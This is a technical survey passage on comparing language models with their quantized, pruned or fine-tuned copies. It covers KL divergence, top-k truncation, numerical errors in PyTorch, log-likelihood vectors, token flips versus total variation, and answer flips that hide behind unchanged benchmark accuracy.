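A vocabulary can contain over 150,000 tokens, so storing every probability at every position takes a lot of space. Hosted services also often return probabilities for only the few most probable tokens. Many comparisons therefore use the top $k$ tokens and need a rule for handling the remaining tokens, called the tail.

One option is to drop the tail and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) notes that this discards all information about the top tokens' total probability. Suppose the reference model gives its top two tokens 0.6 and 0.3, and the changed model gives them 0.4 and 0.2. After rescaling, both models have probabilities of two thirds and one third, so the KL is zero, even though 30% of the probability has moved into the tail.

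The lost information also matters in practice. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) trained a probe to reproduce GPT-2 Small's predictions from its hidden states. Training on the rescaled top 256 tokens cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 GB, but the probe's full KL at the last layer rose from 0.043 to 0.054. The increase is modest given the memory saved, but it confirms that the truncated score is not just a more efficient way to calculate the full one.

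A better option keeps the original probabilities and treats the whole tail as one extra token. In the example, the tail grows from 0.1 to 0.4 and the KL is 0.226. This aggregated version can never exceed the full KL, and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the exact shortfall:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{full}}=\mathrm{KL}_{\text{aggregated}}+p_{\text{tail}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,\text{tail})\,\big\|\,q(\cdot\,|\,\text{tail})\big)$$

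The last factor is the divergence between the two models' distributions within the tail. If the tail in the example had two tokens, with probabilities 0.09 and 0.01 in the reference model and 0.04 and 0.36 in the changed model, the full KL would be 0.402. The aggregated version would leave out 0.176 of that.

Leaving out a small tail can still cause a large shortfall in KL, because the KL within the tail has no upper limit. But according to *Focus on the Core* (2026), leaving the tail out changes Jensen–Shannon divergence by at most $\ln 2$ times the tail's average probability in the two models, or 0.007 when the tail holds 1%.

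Another difficulty arises when the two models' lists of top tokens differ. Suppose the reference list contains "a" with a probability of 0.30, and the changed model's list has only "Paris" at 0.5 and "the" at 0.3. Ignoring "a" would leave out one of the main differences, and treating its missing probability as zero would make the KL infinite. The changed model's listed tokens leave a probability of 0.2 for all others, so "a" has at most 0.2 and contributes at least $0.30\ln(0.30/0.20)=0.12$ to the sum.

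A common fix is for the software to assign every missing token a small fixed probability as a penalty. With a value of one in a million, "a" would contribute 3.8 instead of 0.12. The penalty keeps the score finite and accounts for the missing token, but the score then depends heavily on the value chosen. Scores are comparable only if they use the same value and the same list length.

### Rounding errors in KL code

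KL is hard to calculate accurately when two models are almost identical. In the first row of the table above, the first token contributes +0.01008 to forward KL and the second contributes −0.00987. These terms nearly cancel, and their sum, 0.00021, is about fifty times smaller than either, so a small relative error in one term becomes a large relative error in the sum. As the distributions get closer, the terms shrink in proportion to the difference between them, but KL shrinks in proportion to the square of that difference, so the cancellation gets worse.

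Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured numerical errors in PyTorch's KL formulas in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*. Users have reported negative KL values since 2019, and the standard advice has been to replace them with zero, which leaves errors in the positive values. Across 16 configurations of the formulas in 32-bit arithmetic, 86% of results were off by at least 1% when the true value was near $10^{-7}$. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same problem starts at values about 10,000 times larger, which is within the range of practical comparisons.

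They then compared Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with quantized copies of itself on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text, using 16-bit arithmetic. The two 8-bit copies, one quantized with GPTQ and the other by simple rounding, were nearly lossless.

| Calculation | Error in average KL, GPTQ | Error in average KL, rounding | Tokens with negative KL, GPTQ | Tokens with negative KL, rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
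| PyTorch's standard function | −19.0% | −4.4% | 30.2% | 12.3% |
| Corrected function, same rounded probabilities | +16.5% | +4.4% | 16.9% | 7.5% |
| Corrected calculation from logits | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 0% |

The standard function, with its default averaging option, returned exactly zero for these copies because the average was too small for the number format. PyTorch's other KL function returned infinity for at least 97% of the tokens because about 38% of the probabilities had rounded to zero.

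Correcting the function alone did not help much because the softmax had already rounded the probabilities. Yang and colleagues calculate KL from the differences between logits and write it as a sum of nonnegative terms. Using more precise numbers in the old formula does not replace this method, because rounding may already have removed the information from the inputs.

The errors also affect which layers are chosen when compressing a model. A common method is to quantize most layers and leave the most sensitive ones at higher precision. To rank the 28 layers of the Qwen model, the researchers quantized one at a time to 8 bits and measured the KL, which ranged from only 0.000036 to 0.00026. PyTorch's standard function gave a negative average for 24 of the layers and put 19 of the 378 pairs in the wrong order. When used to choose eight layers to keep at higher precision, several versions of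 the calculation selected one wrong layer. The worst version, which used the 16-bit format BF16, selected four wrong layers, and the true KL of the resulting model was 9.8% higher on separate text.

These are failures of particular configurations, and the most common configuration still selected the right layers. The problem also has much less effect on averages as large as the 0.045 to 0.090 that Chen, Beyer and colleagues found for a 4-bit model. It is most serious for high-quality copies and for estimates of the noise floor. When Yang and colleagues ran one unchanged model with and without reusing stored intermediate results, the standard function misreported the tiny KL by more than 600% in both 32-bit and 16-bit (FP16) arithmetic.

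### Log-likelihood vectors

The divergences above compare two models at a single position and require a shared vocabulary. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (Oyama, Yamagiwa et al., 2025) estimates the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts, even if the models tokenize text differently.

They took 10,000 passages, averaging 972 bytes, from the Pile, a public collection of training text. Each model scores every passage under teacher forcing. Adding up the log-probabilities of a passage's tokens gives its log-likelihood, and the 10,000 log-likelihoods form the model's vector. The researchers then centre the values twice. First they subtract each model's own average, and then they subtract the average over all models for each passage. If $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the centred vectors of two models and $N$ is the number of passages, the estimate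 is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_i,p_j)\approx\frac{\|v_i-v_j\|^2}{2N}$$

The right-hand side is half the variance of the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. This is the same variance approximation, applied to passages instead of tokens. At a single position, tokens are weighted by the reference model's probabilities, but here the passages are sampled from a common source, so the approximation works only if both models are close to that source's distribution.

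Suppose model A gives three passages log-likelihoods of −100, −200 and −300. If model B's log-likelihoods are each 2 nats lower, the two models' centred vectors are identical and the estimated KL is zero. If model C gives −90, −200 and −310, its differences from A are 10, 0 and −10. Their variance is 67, and the estimated KL is half that, or 33 nats. Centring discards the overall difference in how well two models predict the passages, so the researchers keep each model's average as a separate coordinate.

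The method is practical because each model needs to be run only once, even if more are added later. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 10 minutes on one graphics processor. Calculating KL from generated text would require each model to score every other model's output. In the method's map of 1,018 models, the nearest neighbour of Meta-Llama-3-8B is another upload of the same model, and the next is a fine-tuned version of it.

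The vector also shows which passages separate two models, information that a single distance loses. Models trained for programming assign unusually high likelihoods to text from GitHub and Stack Exchange. Models trained on the Pile have higher average likelihoods than their benchmark results would suggest, which reveals their exposure to the test passages. A linear regression on the vectors predicted average scores on six benchmarks with a correlation of 0.98, though this may overstate the method's accuracy, since the regression's training set could include close relatives of a test model.

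A distance also discards the direction of a difference. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, subtracted each model's vector from that of its 8-bit copy. The average cosine similarity of these shifts was 0.98 within the Llama 2 family, 0.96 within Mistral, and 0.67 among nine models picked at random from all families. Quantization therefore seems to alter related models in much the same way, which the sizes of the shifts alone could not have shown.

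### A scale for KL

A KL value is hard to interpret without other values to compare it with. Kishino and colleagues used the same 10,000 passages to measure typical values for different kinds of change. They report these values in bits per byte of text so that models that split text into different tokens can be compared. The comparisons of checkpoints, random seeds and sizes use Pythia, a family of models whose developers published intermediate versions from training.

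| Comparison | Median KL | Mean KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training steps apart, late in training | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 training steps apart, early in training | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| Same design, different random seeds | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Different sizes in one family | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantization | 0.49 | 0.91 |
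| Random pairs of the same type | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 | 5.3 |

The mean for fine-tuning is almost four times the median, so a few fine-tuned models must have moved very far from their originals. For reference, the passages have an estimated entropy of 0.71 bits per byte, roughly the number of bits an ideal model would need to encode each byte.

The rows are mostly in the expected order, but the quantization values are surprisingly high. They are about four times the difference between random seeds, and 4-bit quantization is hardly worse than 8-bit. At about four bytes per token, 0.49 bits per byte is 1.4 nats per token, which is 15 to 30 times the KL that Chen, Beyer and colleagues measured directly for a 4-bit model. They used a different model, number format and set of texts, which may account for some of the gap. The approximation may account for more. The half-variance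 formula assumes a small change, but 0.49 bits per byte is about 330 nats over a whole passage. If quantization degrades a model's predictions much more on some kinds of passage than on others, the variance can greatly exceed the true KL.

The scale is therefore better for ranking changes measured in the same way than for measuring the size of any one change. It also depends on the texts used, although a second random sample from the Pile gave almost the same relative distances between Pythia checkpoints (a correlation of 0.99). Kishino and colleagues did not test text from other domains.

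### Prompts and responses

People mostly use language models to answer prompts, but the original vectors contain log-likelihoods of passages without prompts. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) instead uses the log-likelihoods of fixed responses given their prompts. The squared distance between two models' centred vectors then estimates the KL divergence between their response distributions, averaged over the prompts. The paper maps 552 models this way.

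They also checked the estimate against the definition of KL. Eight models each responded to 10,000 prompts, and the researchers averaged the log-ratio of the probabilities that the models gave to those responses. The two methods' rankings of model pairs had a rank correlation of 0.94. With 24 models and 1,000 prompts, the correlation was 0.83. This is better evidence than the 2025 paper had, since that paper compared whole-text distances with another approximation. However, a rank correlation can confirm only the order of the distances, not their size.

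Because the measurement includes the prompt, the vectors can also show how a change in wording affects a model. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts, repeated the prompts, and did both together. The shift from doing both was close to the sum of the two separate shifts, with a median relative error of 6%. Adding the two distances would not have predicted the combined distance, because it also depends on the directions of the shifts.

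Another variant subtracts the response's log-likelihood without the prompt, to measure how much more likely the prompt makes the response. Compared with the models they came from, three models trained on Tulu 3, a set of prompts and responses, all scored higher on Tulu 3 and lower on another set, Infinity-Instruct. But a model trained on Infinity-Instruct gained only 0.4 nats on that set, from 46.9 to 47.3, so the variant is not yet a dependable way to identify training data.

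### Rare events

We can calculate KL exactly at a single position by summing over every token in the vocabulary. There are too many possible texts to do the same for whole-text distributions, so their KL has to be estimated from a sample. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* that no sample size makes this estimate reliable in general.

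An evaluator receives two models and a sample of texts from the true distribution, and must choose the model closer to that distribution. The chosen model's divergence may exceed the better model's by a constant factor plus a small additive error. Even with this allowance, no method can meet the standard for every pair of models when the divergence is KL.

The proof needs only three outcomes. Two models assign the same probability, nearly 1, to a common outcome. The first model gives outcome B a small probability $\eta$ and outcome A the far smaller probability $\eta e^{-M}$, and the second model swaps these two probabilities. The KL between the models is almost exactly $\eta M$. If $\eta$ is one in a million and $M$ is 10 million, the KL is 10 nats, but a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including A or B. Otherwise, the evaluator sees only the common outcome and can only guess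 which model is the true one.

The same problem affects an engineer who has both models and samples texts from the reference. The average log-ratio will usually be zero, because the sample will contain none of the texts that account for all of the divergence. The theorem therefore means that a stable average over many texts cannot rule out a large KL without some independent limit on how far the two models' probabilities can differ. It does not imply that typical estimates are wrong by 10 nats, because values of $M$ as large as 10 million are not realistic for an ordinary language model.

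Total variation is less vulnerable to rare events, since an event with a probability of one in a million can contribute no more than about one in a million to it. Aiyer and colleagues show that an evaluator can choose between two models so that the chosen model's total variation distance from the true distribution is at most three times that of the better model, plus a small error. They also show that no method can guarantee a smaller factor. Average log-likelihood, the quantity behind perplexity, does not provide this guarantee, because one text with an extremely low probability can dominate the average while hardly affecting total variation.

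Limiting the influence of extreme texts makes an estimate more stable but also changes the quantity being estimated. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues raise the lowest 2% of log-likelihoods to a fixed minimum before they calculate distances. In the Pythia comparisons, Kishino and colleagues also remove the 300 passages whose likelihoods changed most abruptly during training, the most extreme of which was a meaningless repeated string of characters. Both steps make sense for mapping typical behaviour, but they would hide a change that affected only such passages.

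## What averaging over tokens hides

A mean KL divergence of 0.01 nats can come from 0.01 nats at every token, or from 1 nat at one token in a hundred and zero at the others. In the first case, the two models' top predictions can differ wherever the reference model's top two candidates have similar probabilities. In the second, they can differ on at most 1% of tokens. Averaging the square root of each token's KL separates the two cases, giving 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

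Felicio measured how much this matters in practice, using 802 altered copies of 19 open language models. The copies cover nine kinds of change: simple rounding of the weights, two more careful quantization methods (GPTQ and AWQ), three ways of setting weights to zero, quantization of the stored attention data, removal of whole layers, and random noise. Felicio compared the models on five sets of text: grade-school maths problems, multiple-choice questions, a mixture of the maths problems with questions machine-translated into Portuguese, Wikipedia passages continued by the models, and real Wikipedia text. Felicio counted token flips under teacher forcing. A token flip is a position where the original model and the altered copy have different most probable tokens.

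### Why flips follow the square root of KL

Suppose only two tokens are possible at each position, and the gap between their logits is uniformly distributed from 0 to 10. Compression widens or narrows each gap by 0.1, with equal probability. The top token changes only if the gap was below 0.1 and compression narrowed it. Gaps below 0.1 occur at 1% of positions, and compression narrows half of them, so the top token changes at 0.5% of positions. The half-variance formula gives a mean KL of 0.00025 nats.

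If the shift doubles to 0.2, twice as many gaps are small enough to close, and 1% of tokens flip. But KL grows with the square of the shift, so it quadruples to 0.001 nats. The share of tokens that flip therefore grows with the square root of KL.

Real models come close to this square-root relation. Felicio fitted a power of KL to the flip rate for each combination of model and text, and the average exponent ranged from 0.48 on real Wikipedia text to 0.53 on maths. For a given model and text, all nine kinds of change followed nearly the same curve, with average deviations of at most 5.5%. The relation holds up to a KL of about 0.25 nats. Beyond that, the flip rate first grows faster than the square root and then levels off, because at 2 bits per weight nearly every token has already flipped.

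As a result, KL improves proportionally more than the model's choices do. Google trained some versions of its Gemma 3 models to withstand 4-bit quantization. Compared with ordinary models quantized in the same format, these versions had 29% to 57% as much KL but 55% to 77% as many flips.

### The averaging factor

The same KL can mean very different flip rates on different text. The ratio of the flip rate to the square root of KL varied fourfold across models and texts, from 0.13 to 0.57. Felicio splits this ratio into three parts, where a bar stands for the mean over tokens:

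$$\frac{\text{flip rate}}{\sqrt{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}}}=\frac{\text{flip rate}}{\overline{\mathrm{TV}}}\times\frac{\overline{\mathrm{TV}}}{\overline{\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}}}\times\frac{\overline{\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}}}{\sqrt{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}}}$$

The equation always holds because the terms in the middle cancel. The last fraction, the averaging factor, equals 1 when every token has the same KL and falls as the divergence concentrates on fewer tokens. It is 1 in the first opening case and 0.1 in the second.

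The middle fraction stayed between 0.44 and 0.51, while the averaging factor ranged from 0.31 to 0.82 and accounted for 70% of the variation in the whole ratio (on a log scale). The averaging factor was typically 0.38 on maths, where the models are nearly certain of most tokens, and 0.75 on real Wikipedia text, where they are uncertain about more tokens. At a mean KL of 0.01 nats, typical values of all three fractions imply that about 1.8% of tokens flip on maths and about 4.4% on Wikipedia.

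A reader who compares KL values from two reports can therefore pick the wrong model. Felicio took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with more flips had the smaller divergence.

| Copies compared | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
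| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

### Why total variation tracks flips

Mean total variation approximates the flip rate without any conversion. Across the 802 copies, the ratio of flip rate to mean total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the ratios lay between 0.89 and 1.29.

The two-token example shows why the ratio is near 1. If the leading token has probability $p$, a small shift in the logit gap changes $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times the shift. Averaged over gaps from 0 to 10, a shift of 0.1 gives a total variation of 0.005, which matches the flip rate of 0.5%. At many positions the leading token loses a little probability without flipping, while at a few it flips after losing only a little, and these effects balance. In real distributions, small gaps are more common than large ones, which adds flips, and tokens outside the leading pair also gain and lose probability,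 which adds total variation. These two differences from the example largely cancel.

This balance is typical but not guaranteed. Felicio also proved a bound that always holds. If the top token changes, the total variation at that position must be at least half the margin, here the difference in probability between the reference model's first and second choices. The first choice's loss and the new leader's gain must together cover the margin, and neither can exceed the total variation. In the "Paris" example, the margin is 0.226, so a flip needs a total variation of at least 0.113. Averaging over positions gives, for any threshold $h$,

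$$\text{flip rate}\le F(h)+\frac{2\,\overline{\mathrm{TV}}}{h}$$

where $F(h)$ is the share of positions with a margin below $h$. With a mean total variation of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.2, at most 10% of tokens can flip, plus however many had margins below 0.2. The real flip rates were typically only 16% of the bound. The bound suits an engineer who needs a worst case, while the ratio of about 1 gives a better estimate.

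### Predictions on new text and new models

Felicio registered five predictions before eight of the models wrote a new set of texts, solutions to Python programming tasks.

| Prediction | Models that met it |
|---|---|
| Flips grow as KL to a power between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 of 8 |
| Flip rate divided by total variation is between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Total variation divided by the mean square root of KL is between 0.44 and 0.51 | 4 of 8 |
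| The averaging factor predicts the ratio of flips to root KL within 15% | 3 of 8 |
| Every kind of change is within 5.5% of a shared KL curve | 0 of 8 |

The predicted range for total variation was wide, but the observed ratios were all between 0.98 and 1.05. The last prediction was stricter than the original finding, which concerned averages over models. Only 38% of the original combinations would have met it. Still, some kinds of compression deviated from the shared curve by as much as 43%. On code, pruning half the weights spread the divergence more evenly across tokens than other changes did, so the averaging factor depended on the compression method as well as the text.

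A second registered test used three models from outside the study and included quantization software used in practice. The power law held in all 12 combinations of model and text, and the ratio of flips to total variation was in the expected range for 37 of the 38 copies that used real software or came from public releases. But the ratio fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo on code, below the registered limit. When Felicio used one text to predict flips on another, predictions from total variation were typically off by 9.5% to 15.6%, depending on the model, and those from KL by 34% to 53%. The registered limit for total variation was 10%, which Mistral-Nemo exceeded. The test supports no conclusion about the 8-bit format FP8, because 10 of the 12 FP8 runs produced invalid numbers.

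Speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and a larger model checks them in a single pass, provides a practical test. With greedy decoding, the larger model accepts a token only if it is its own first choice, so every flip causes a rejection. Felicio tested two Qwen3 models with a total of 12 drafts in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Acceptance rates predicted from total variation had average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%, while those predicted from KL were off by 2.5% to 5.1% on maths and by 18% to 22% on code.

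Felicio's formula overestimated acceptance for every pair in a larger set of 43 pairs of models, by about two percentage points. The formula treats flips as independent, but they tend to cluster. No mean over tokens can show this clustering. Using the full sequence of agreements and disagreements removed most of the error.

A flip rate also doesn't measure how the flips affect accuracy. On maths problems, two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B had the same KL of 0.10 nats and nearly the same flip rate, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

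### Where divergence concentrates

How much a change matters depends partly on where in the text it occurs. Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026), in *Precision on Demand*, compared an 8-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B with a 4-bit version at 36,724 positions in maths solutions. The mean KL divergence was 0.0203 nats, and 3.79% of tokens flipped. The 15% of positions with the highest KL divergence accounted for 85% of the total, so they averaged 0.115 nats, about 32 times as much as the rest.

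These positions differed slightly from the ones where tokens flipped. The 15% of positions where the 4-bit version's top two logits were closest contained 94% of the flips but only 55% of the KL.

In language models, high KL tends to occur where the reference model is uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers, with a 3-bit copy. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, the rank correlation between KL and the original model's entropy was 0.92. When the researchers averaged KL separately for each token the 3-bit copy chose, it was highest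 for words that express hesitation or start a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and lowest for mathematical and formatting tokens.

These words help explain how the copy failed. Its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average chain of thought grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. In 139 of its 265 wrong answers, it had found the correct answer and then abandoned it, compared with 19 of the original's 72. Lotfi and colleagues then lowered the logits of 50 hand-picked hesitation words. The number of abandoned answers fell to 58 and accuracy rose to 61.2%, whereas penalizing 50 random tokens had little effect. This is good evidence that the hesitation words caused some of the errors, but not all of them, since the copy still got 194 answers wrong.

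Quantization can cause more errors on mathematical tokens even when their KL is low. According to *ReQAT* (2026), it lowers the top token's probability where the model is confident, which is mostly at digits and operators, so sampling picks a wrong symbol more often. Suppose the chance of a wrong digit rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. The KL at each digit is only 0.0016 nats, but a solution with 1,000 digits would contain two errors on average instead of 0.1.

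Opposite changes can also cancel in an average. *ReSET* (2026) found that quantization raised entropy at confident symbol tokens but lowered it at very uncertain tokens in difficult reasoning steps, often words such as "Alternatively". Helcig and colleagues found another difference that depends on confidence when they compared two ways of spacing the values that quantized weights can take, symmetrically around zero or fitted to the weights' actual range. Symmetric spacing caused more flips at every level of entropy, but the gap was widest, at up to three times as many, where the original model was most confident.

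The link between KL and uncertainty does not hold for every model. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues, 2026) compared four models that predict amino acids instead of words with their 4-bit copies, and plotted the KL against the original model's entropy and against position in the sequence. ProLLaMA and ProGen2 had low KL throughout. ProtGPT2 changed most where it was fairly uncertain, and its KL rose along the sequence. ProteinGLM changed most where it was confident, and its KL jumped after the first few tokens and then declined. The mean KL would have shown that ProteinGLM was the most affected model, but not that quantization had disturbed its most confident predictions. The full and 4-bit models still generated proteins with very similar predicted structures, although those from ProLLaMA and ProteinGLM had lower scores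 for similarity to known proteins.

Fine-tuning can concentrate divergence at a few positions even more than quantization does. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions after training with DAPO, and at more than 98% after training with SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts, changed many more positions.

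The team then tested whether the few changed positions accounted for the gain in accuracy. They let the original model write solutions to competition maths problems, but took the next token from the SimpleRL model wherever the two models diverged strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching the SimpleRL model. In the opposite experiment, about 29 tokens from the original model brought the SimpleRL model back down to 8%. Most of the replacement tokens looked like reasonable alternatives, so a reader inspecting them one by one could have dismissed them as harmless.

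### What fixed text leaves out

Teacher forcing on the reference model's own replies can miss faults that appear only in text the reference model would not write. Suppose a changed model is identical to the reference model, except that it begins 5% of its replies with a token the reference model never uses, then repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. On the reference model's replies, the two models differ only at the first token, where the KL is $-\ln 0.95$, or about 0.05 nats. The average over a 1,000-token reply is about 0.00005 nats, although 5% of the changed model's replies are useless.

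In free generation, the first flip can come very early. Khan and colleagues let the 4-bit model write its own solutions to 150 problems. If flips had occurred at random at the average rate of 3.79%, the median first difference from the 8-bit model's solutions would have been at about token 18. It was at token 2. Different text is not necessarily worse, though the 4-bit model solved 55.3% of the problems and the 8-bit model 64.0%, a gap of borderline statistical significance.

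A comparison that uses teacher forcing cannot detect errors that compound through changed text, because the tested model never continues from its own output. Helcig and colleagues used this method to score a quantized copy of Qwen3-8B on the original's replies to 15 prompts. Only 124 of 6,531 tokens flipped, at fairly even intervals. They conclude that quantization errors do not compound over longer texts, but their test could not have detected this kind of compounding.

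Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, found signs of such compounding. They compressed three Qwen3 models to below 3 bits per weight and retrained them to match the originals on fixed text. The retrained models kept less of the originals' performance on tasks that needed longer replies.

| Benchmark | Typical reply of the original, in tokens | Share of the original's score kept |
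|---|---|---|
| Nine question-answering tests | None (scored by likelihood) | 86% |
| GSM8K, grade-school maths | 130 | 56% |
| MBPP, programming | 130 | 59% |
| MATH-500, harder maths | 410 | 27% |
| AMC23, competition maths | 3,200 | 16% |

The contrast is smaller than the 86% implies. Before retraining, the compressed models scored zero on every task that required writing, yet they kept 56% to 76% of the original model's score on the question-answering tests, presumably by guessing. Counting only the score above that level, the retrained models kept about 60%, close to the figure for GSM8K. The later rows also involve harder problems, so length may not explain the whole decline.

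The replies themselves are better evidence. On MATH-500, a compressed and retrained Qwen3-0.6B ran out of tokens on 95% of problems, versus 27% for the original, and 70% of its replies ended in repeated phrases, versus 12%. The two models finished replies at similar rates for the first few dozen tokens. Chen, Liu and colleagues then trained the compressed model on its own replies, with the original or a larger model scoring each token. The share of replies ending in repetition fell to 17%, and accuracy rose from 10.4% to 24.2%, near the original's 27.2%. This training also rewarded correct answers, which may account for part of the gain.

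Replies can differ even when the weights are the same, so checking whether two models write identical replies is not a good substitute for teacher forcing. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Navin Kumar R (2026) ran an unchanged Qwen3-0.6B in several ways that are mathematically equivalent but round numbers differently. Padding the prompt with blank tokens changed 68% of replies of up to 128 tokens, and processing four prompts together changed 69%. Repeating a run exactly changed none. Every first difference occurred where the top two logits were at most 0.375 apart, which was true of only 10.9% of positions. The share of changed replies also grew with length, from 32% by token 64 to 60% by token 128 when the model checked four proposed tokens at a time, as in speculative decoding.

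A better approach is to measure divergence on both models' texts. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) did this for a model that handles images and text and was trained to imitate a larger one. It summed the KL along fixed replies, then along replies the smaller model wrote. The difference between the two sums grew with reply length. Both models still receive the same preceding text at each position, but the second sum includes situations created by the smaller model's own output.

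### What to report besides the mean

Quantiles take almost no extra computation, since the software has already calculated a value for every token. In the opening example, the median and 99.5th percentile of KL are both 0.01 nats in the first case, while in the second the median is zero and the 99.5th percentile is 1 nat. Plotting each token's KL against the reference model's entropy and against position can reveal patterns like ProteinGLM's, and listing the tokens with the highest KL can reveal patterns like the hesitation words.

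Counting flips takes no more computation than measuring KL, so it is also worth doing when both models can be run on the intended task. Felicio recommends the flip rate for uses that need exact agreement, and total variation for comparisons between reports. KL is adequate for ranking copies of one model on one text. Counting flips requires precise logits. In 16-bit BF16, a median of 1.16% of positions had an exact tie for the highest logit, so Felicio recalculated the logits in 32-bit arithmetic for analyses that depended on margins.

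A report should identify the text used and whether a person, the reference model or the changed model wrote it. Evaluators should also check that the text is normal, without problems such as heavy repetition. When Felicio had chat models continue raw Wikipedia text with greedy decoding, nearly all of the Gemma models' continuations became repetitive, and the number of flips for a given root KL fell about tenfold. For models that will write long replies, the report should also include the accuracy and average length of freely generated replies, and the shares that reach the token limit or end in repetition.

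## Changed answers behind an unchanged score

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 test questions correctly. After quantization, it gets 60 of those 700 wrong and 60 of the other 300 right. Its accuracy is still 70%, but there have been 120 answer flips, which are changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between gains and losses, so accuracy can stay at 70% with no flips or with as many as 600, 300 in each direction.

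Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced answer flips as a way to evaluate compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. Felicio mentions a forerunner, "label loyalty", which another group defined in 2021 for compressed versions of BERT. Dutta and colleagues compared 16-bit Llama 2 and Yi chat models with copies made by six quantization methods, on seven tests. Accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point and rarely by more than two, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The rows below come from MMLU, a four-option test of general and specialist knowledge.

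| Model and quantization | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy, points | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GPTQ, 8-bit weights | 47.2% | +0.08 | 0.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 47.2% | −2.36 | 13.6% |
| Llama-2-13B, AWQ, 4-bit weights | 53.5% | −0.15 | 6.4% |
| Llama-2-70B, bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 63.2% | −0.78 | 5.7% |
| Yi-6B, bitsandbytes, 8-bit | 63.0% | 0.00 | 3.6% |

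Only the gentlest method, GPTQ with 8-bit weights, left nearly all answers unchanged. The closest match to the opening example was on GSM8K's maths problems, where an 8-bit copy of Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.5%, the same as the original, although 12.4% of its answers had flipped. Pruning had a similar effect. As the researchers removed more of Llama-2-13B's last layers, its MMLU accuracy changed only modestly while flips rose almost linearly.

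Flips also tracked KL divergence closely. Across the models and quantization methods tested on MMLU, the rank correlation between the two was 0.98.

A flip count omits changes from one wrong answer to another. Dutta and colleagues left these out because wrong answers in free text seldom match exactly even when little has changed, and because users may care less about such changes. Including them would have raised the MMLU counts by 43%.

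### Why gains nearly match losses

Quantization corrects almost as many answers as it spoils, which seems odd for two reasons. On a four-option test, changing a right answer always makes it wrong, but only one of the three options a wrong answer can change to is right. A model with an accuracy above 50% also has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

Dutta and colleagues explain the near-balance by the margin, which is the gap in probability between the top two answer options. Margins are smaller when the model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often than right ones. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones.

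The 4-bit copy of this model changed 5.0% of the original's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Since the original was right on 63% of questions, these changes affected 3.2% and 4.9% of the test, respectively. About half of the changed wrong answers became right, more than the third expected by chance, so the right option must often have been the model's second choice. These gains made up 2.4% of the test and offset most of the 3.2% lost.

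Severe damage upsets this balance because it also changes answers to questions with wide margins. If a changed model guessed at random on a four-option test where the reference model scored 70%, it would lose three quarters of the right answers, or 52.5% of the test, and correct only a quarter of the wrong ones, or 7.5%.

### Flips and the quality of longer replies

Flips that balance out do not make a model worse at the test, but the model may be worse at other tasks. Dutta and colleagues checked this with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and had GPT-4 score the replies out of ten. The original Llama-2-70B scored 7.43, and its six quantized copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23. Among the larger models, copies with more flips on MMLU tended to score lower on MT-Bench.

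The evidence is suggestive at best. Two quantized copies of Llama-2-13B scored about 0.3 points higher than the original, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in GPT-4's scoring. Noise of that size could also explain part of the drop for the 70B model. All six of its copies scored lower than the original, but they are all compared with the same original score, and if that score was high by chance, every copy would look worse.

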